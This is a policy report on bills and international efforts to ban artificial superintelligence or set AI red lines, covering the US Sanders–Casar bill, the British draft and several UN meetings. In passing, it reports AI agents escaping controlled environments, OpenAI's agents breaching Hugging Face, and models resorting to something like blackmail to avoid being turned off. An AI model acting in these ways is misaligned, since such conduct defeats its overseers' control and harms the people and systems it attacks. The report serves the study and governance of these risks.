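The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the bill "long odds" in a Congress that Republicans then controlled. Several employees of AI companies still endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". That is a weaker claim than the bill's, because it doesn't imply that the ban should be permanent.

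The bill to ban superintelligence is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Its sponsors asked Democrats to make it a top priority if they won the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. After Democrats won both chambers, Landes reported that both versions were still in committee. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, had just called for federal regulation, a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

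The election improved the bill's chances of getting a hearing much more than its chances of becoming law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs after 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then. In the new Congress, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings, summon company executives and bring the bill to a vote. But most Senate legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, the sponsors cannot expect a law before his term ends in January 2029.

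They may be aiming partly at the 2028 presidential race. The Los Angeles Times expected AI to be a growing issue in that race and described possible candidates rushing out their own proposals. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Most candidates will probably find it easier to promise regulation than a ban.

Local anger at AI companies also does not amount to support for the bill. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 data centre measures on US ballots in November, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Refusing a data centre makes it slightly harder to train large models, but it doesn't show whether a town's residents object to someone building a superintelligence elsewhere.

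Proposals milder than the ban sought by Sanders and Casar may attract more Republicans. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would have to assess systems approaching superintelligence, which it describes as able to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control.

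Legislators can support evaluation even if they are unsure how dangerous superintelligence is. Evaluation could also produce some of the evidence that supporters of a ban need. Pause advocates object that the government would again be measuring the danger while companies built superintelligence. S. 2938 had not reached a floor debate either when LegisLetter described it.

ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten of the 435 House members, from both parties, urged their leaders in early September to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments. They asked for oversight in general, not specifically a ban on superintelligence.

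### Signatures and debates in Westminster

The British campaign began by collecting signatures. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported in December 2025 that ControlAI had more than 100 supporters among UK parliamentarians, including former defence and AI ministers. It had 125 by the following May, and in September the Labour MP Alex Sobel was still writing of "over 125" in PoliticsHome.

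These supporters recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, but the statement they signed does not mention a ban, so they could vote against one without contradicting it. Even if all of them sat in the 650-member House of Commons and voted for a ban, they would be far short of a majority.

Members also raised superintelligence in debates, mostly in the House of Lords. In the Commons, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes the official record. It took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot call a vote.

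The Lords then returned to the subject four times in under four weeks. In a debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax asked ministers to protect humanity from risks including extinction, and feared that they might have only about five years to do it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Peers questioned ministers about superintelligence on 26 January. Three days later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government what plans it had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for supporting him (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This was the closest of the four to a debate on the ban itself, but it was a question to ministers, so peers had nothing to vote on.

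Baroness Berger, another Labour peer, asked on 3 February when the government expected superintelligence and how it would affect the country. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By July, Fortune (2026) had quoted Berger's warning that companies were racing towards superintelligence while admitting it could be an existential threat.

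Ministers made few commitments in their replies. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd told a peer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that a range of existing rules already applied to AI. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan used the same phrase to an MP in December and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on gathering evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records both answers. When peers pressed for legislation in January, a minister replied that the government did not speculate about future sessions, as Westminster Brief shows. The debates put the government's position on record and showed campaigners which members were interested enough to attend.

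### What the British bill would forbid

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, telling the Commons that nobody knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. ControlAI had drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its page *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details below come from ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Sobel's version may differ in places, though the definition that Pinsent Masons quotes from it is worded almost identically.

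| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
| Other advanced models | Pause above 10²⁵ operations, then federal approval | No compute limit; developers must take precautions against improving four dangerous skills |
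| Automated AI research | Halt when AI develops new AI "instead of humans" | A crime unless a person sets or approves each main stage beforehand |
| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | Life |
| Penalty for a company | Dissolution and loss of assets | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| Work towards a treaty | Becomes US policy | Home Secretary must seek one and help convene two ministerial meetings a year |

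ControlAI defines superintelligence by its power over the state, which avoids a comparison with human intelligence. This suits lawyers better than a definition that refers to "most domains", but, as with MIRI's definition, no inspector could safely test for it. The draft therefore relies on restricting three precursors: computing power, dangerous skills and automated AI research.

The draft requires the main providers of computing power to keep a register of their customers and report how much each one uses, but it sets no limit on training. The four dangerous skills are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the AI system can do it independently. The draft still treats a system as independent when a person takes part in name only, so a company could not avoid the rule by having an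 employee press a button.

The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering the training data and making sure training does not reward these skills. The hacking rule covers the kind of ability that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face.

The draft sets no minimum level for these skills. If a developer intentionally makes "a material improvement" in any of them, however weak the system is to begin with, the draft counts that as helping to develop superintelligence. A British security company that trained a small model to break into test networks unaided could commit an offence punishable by life imprisonment, even if criminals could already download a better model. Critics find most red lines too high, but ControlAI has set this one very low, and Parliament would probably have to add a threshold before passing the bill.

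A developer whose general model became better at hacking as a side effect would be in a slightly stronger position. The court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, but prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had ignored the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. In Britain, staff could not defend themselves against a charge of intentional development by showing that they had followed their company's own safety commitments, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

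The rule on automated AI research applies only if AI influences the goals or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage". A company could therefore let AI propose an entire research programme, have a manager approve each stage, and avoid the offence. The Global Call's line on self-improvement has the same gap. ControlAI closed it for dangerous skills, where nominal human involvement does not count, and could use the same wording here.

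The draft also gives the Home Secretary an emergency power that works like a red line with a safety buffer. If a dangerous skill has reached or is approaching a level that threatens national security, the Home Secretary can order the developer to stop for up to six months, even if it has broken no law. The Home Secretary can renew the order after a review and a statement to Parliament. The word "approaching" lets the government act before the danger arrives, but it also gives one minister wide discretion over which companies to stop.

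The offences would apply only where a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it would be the most affected of the leading developers, even if it trained its models abroad. The law would not cover OpenAI's work in San Francisco. DeepMind could move its research out of London, and the law would not reduce the danger to Britain from a superintelligence built in California.

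Sobel accepts that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself. He argues in PoliticsHome that it would force the government to confront the threat, and he wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. That is a reasonable case for the treaty duty, which would oblige ministers to start talks whatever other countries did, but a weaker one for imposing life sentences before any other country has agreed to do the same.

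### The British government's answer

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government won't support it but is "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. This was a small change from the previous winter, when ministers mostly pointed to existing rules and research.

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP proposed it, not the government. Such bills usually have little chance without government support, and members often propose them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). A few have become major laws, including the one that legalised abortion in 1967, but that bill passed only after the government allowed extra time for it. Sobel's bill would need similar help.

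Sobel has also worked with ControlAI on a narrower measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that more than ten MPs from several parties support the proposal. The amendment would define superintelligence in law, perhaps for the first time, but would not ban its development.

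The amendment is much closer than the bill to the targeted measures the government says it is considering. It could also become law sooner, because Sobel wants to attach it to a bill that the government is already committed to passing. Its weakness as a safety measure is that ministers would use it only once an emergency had begun, and only on data centres in Britain.

ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons. It provides a ready-made draft, which saves them the hardest part of the work. Those who adopt a text like the British one will have to decide whether to keep its low threshold for dangerous skills.

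## What have governments done about red lines by the end-2026 deadline?

Governments have not reached the international agreement on red lines that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* called for by the end of 2026. At the end of November, there was no public sign that they had started negotiating one. They discussed AI far more than before, though. More than 20 leaders asked for stronger control of the most advanced models, the UN's human rights chief called for red lines by name, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these steps prohibits any use or behaviour of AI.

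The organisers defend red lines as "the most practical step the global community can take now", so it is fair to judge the proposal by their own timetable.

### The planned route

In their FAQ, the organisers suggested a series of diplomatic steps leading to treaty negotiations. The table compares the plan with what happened.

| Planned step | Planned date | Position at the end of November 2026 |
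|---|---|---|
| The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | Before the India summit | The panel published its first brief in September, on loss of human control |
| States endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India | February 2026 | The organisers held a workshop there and report no lines endorsed by states |
| The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance sets out red lines in an outcome document | July 2026 | The Geneva proposals were about connecting existing initiatives |
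| A General Assembly resolution invites negotiations, or willing ministers launch them | End of 2026 | No sign of either |

The India summit was the first chance to turn the promises that companies made in Seoul into thresholds shared by governments. The campaign's organisers hoped that states would then write these into national regulation and public procurement. Their summer account of the campaign's progress mentions only their own workshop in Delhi. They would probably have reported an endorsement by states if there had been one.

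The scientific panel's brief appeared on 21 September, seven months after the summit that the organisers wanted it to inform. It covered AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). It also described July's Hugging Face breach, which gave diplomats a concrete case to discuss.

All 193 UN member states met with companies, academics and civil society at an international AI forum for the first time on 6 and 7 July in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists the forum's subjects as safe development, gaps in poorer countries' capacity, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's effects on society and the economy. States could discuss red lines under safe development, but nothing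 obliges them to agree on any.

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) predicted that the dialogue and the panel would be "mostly powerless", and the first session did little to disprove this. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the main proposal as a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a supranational regulator. The next session is in New York in May 2027, five months after the deadline.

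Other work in Geneva that week may prove more useful to red lines than the dialogue. Bilel Jamoussi of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, argued that technical standards are the most practical place to start because consensus on governance has been hard to reach. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI*, his agency is building a testing system from a standard for benchmarking AI models that it adopted in 2025. A red line on AI abilities needs a test that every country accepts, and this system could supply one, though someone would still have to decide which results are unacceptable.

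Bodies that already enforce a treaty can move faster. In March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reported on possible ways to misuse AI in connection with chemical weapons. The Global Call's organisers think lists of such misuses could become the basis of red lines. The OPCW already has inspectors and a convention that prohibits chemical weapons, so it does not need a new agreement on AI to begin.

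### September at the United Nations

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that, at a minimum, the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains must "come together around agreed red lines" with independent verification, according to the transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC63* (2026). That group is much smaller than the whole UN, and it could enforce a rule by controlling the supply of chips. It would have to include the United States. Türk cannot bind any state, and he said he would write to AI companies about the steps within their control.

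Türk did not list red lines, but he said that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". As a rule, this would be a red line on behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, pointed out that both examples had precedents, in the July Hugging Face breach and in published tests where models resorted to something like blackmail. A rule in Türk's words would therefore have applied only after the breach had begun, which is what pause advocates complain about.

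Two weeks later President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its endorsers include the leaders of Germany, Canada, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

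This group is close to the coalition of willing states that the Global Call's organisers hoped for, but its members did not launch negotiations. Under their proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, so any response would come late, though a permanent institution with inspectors could shorten the delay.

Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reported that neither the United States nor China signed. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared warnings about AI with those about global warming. He said the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and would not "stifle growth", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

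The American position had barely changed since the Security Council's debate a year earlier. Axios (2025) reported that no US officials spoke at an event on red lines held alongside the 2025 General Assembly. The Global Call's organisers list Vice President JD Vance among political leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with that position.

Attention to AI still grew. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier. President Lula of Brazil, who spoke before Trump, called for regulating AI and large technology companies.

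On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council had discussed AI more generally in 2023 and 2024. At this meeting it heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio called for licensing the most advanced AI.

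Amodei made the most specific request for a prohibition, asking for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). The ban is a red line on use and would not limit what Anthropic builds. It should be one of the easiest red lines to accept, since the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons themselves.

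Delangue said Hugging Face had defended itself against OpenAI's agents with a Chinese model because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools (The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). His account suggests that a red line on cyberattacks could leave defenders worse off than attackers if it removed hacking skills from every lawful model.

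Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and wanted international bodies to share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not have to make a decision. The United States could also veto any binding resolution.

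The United States and China found some common ground that week. Their officials had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security before Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. On 25 September the United States announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. "Super Intelligence" here means AI of any kind.

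An incident channel does not prohibit anything, and officials would use it only after something had gone wrong. It could still help stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. Officials would also have to agree on a definition of reportable incidents, which might later become part of a red line. The channel was the only bilateral AI safety commitment between the two leading AI powers announced in 2026.

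### Autonomous weapons as a test case

One of the Global Call's ten example red lines would prohibit weapons that kill without meaningful human control. States have discussed such weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

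Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules. Campaigners said most countries supported work towards a treaty. But decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country can block them. Campaigners blamed mainly Russia but also the United States. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by 2026. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

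In several ways, this should have been an easy red line to agree on. It concerns what people do with a weapon, so nobody has to measure an AI system's general abilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross supports human control over the use of force, and diplomats have had more than a decade to settle the wording. The harm from delay is also visible. In his September speech, Türk cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before, and that Ukraine had also tested such weapons.

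But armies want autonomous weapons. No government wants an AI system that copies itself across the internet against its owner's wishes, so rival powers may find that easier to prohibit. A line against self-improvement, however, could meet the same resistance as the line on weapons, because a government might well want AI that improves itself quickly if it expected to keep control and build it before its rivals did.

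The forum also contributed to the failure in Geneva. Consensus in this same convention had blocked supporters of a landmine ban, so they left and negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty separately. The Global Call's organisers cite that treaty as a precedent. The seven countries could do the same, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, urged states to start work immediately on the strongest possible instrument. A separate treaty could bind its members by 2028 and stigmatise the weapons elsewhere, though Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

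### A new deadline

Two days after the weapons talks ended, Guterres opened a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, co-hosted by the UN and Barbados. He asked governments to create a multilateral framework with credible independent oversight for managing AI risks by the following year (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). At the close, he made the more modest request that they "begin discussions" on the framework (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

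Even if governments meet this target, the framework will arrive up to a year after the Global Call's deadline, and it may not prohibit anything. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that Guterres suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight. He said the purpose was "not to stop innovation or spread fear". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan.

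Guterres was firmer about weapons. On 24 November he told the Security Council that only human beings should decide to use nuclear weapons. He also repeated his call for negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Both subjects are on the Global Call's list of examples.

The Paris Call for AI Security may be more likely to affect companies. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a country's market. If middle powers adopted this condition, which is so far only Macron's suggestion, they could pressure American developers without Washington's consent, although Washington might retaliate.

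### Has any government asked the world to ban superintelligence?

There is no record of a government endorsing a prohibition on superintelligence at the international level. The reported demands of the Finnish–Norwegian call, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit do not include such a prohibition. A delegation may have raised the idea in one of the 128 speeches that mentioned AI, but no group of states has adopted it. The American and British bills that would commit their governments to seeking a treaty have not passed.

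Red lines have therefore won more official support than a ban. Türk asked for them by name, and more than 20 leaders accept that crossing a capability threshold should have some international consequence. Red lines are easier to endorse than a ban, but they may not be easier to turn into binding rules, since neither demand has produced a binding international rule.

Trump's objection also applies to both red lines and a ban on superintelligence. He rejected any international control of AI, so asking for less has not brought the United States closer to signing. Asking for less has helped with middle powers, which have signed several general statements. Nobody knows how those governments would respond to a formal proposal for a ban, since no state appears to have made one to them.

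In the few weeks left of 2026, the General Assembly could still pass a resolution inviting negotiations. France holds the G7 presidency until 31 December and has made AI safety one of its priorities. Either could complete the last step of the organisers' plan.
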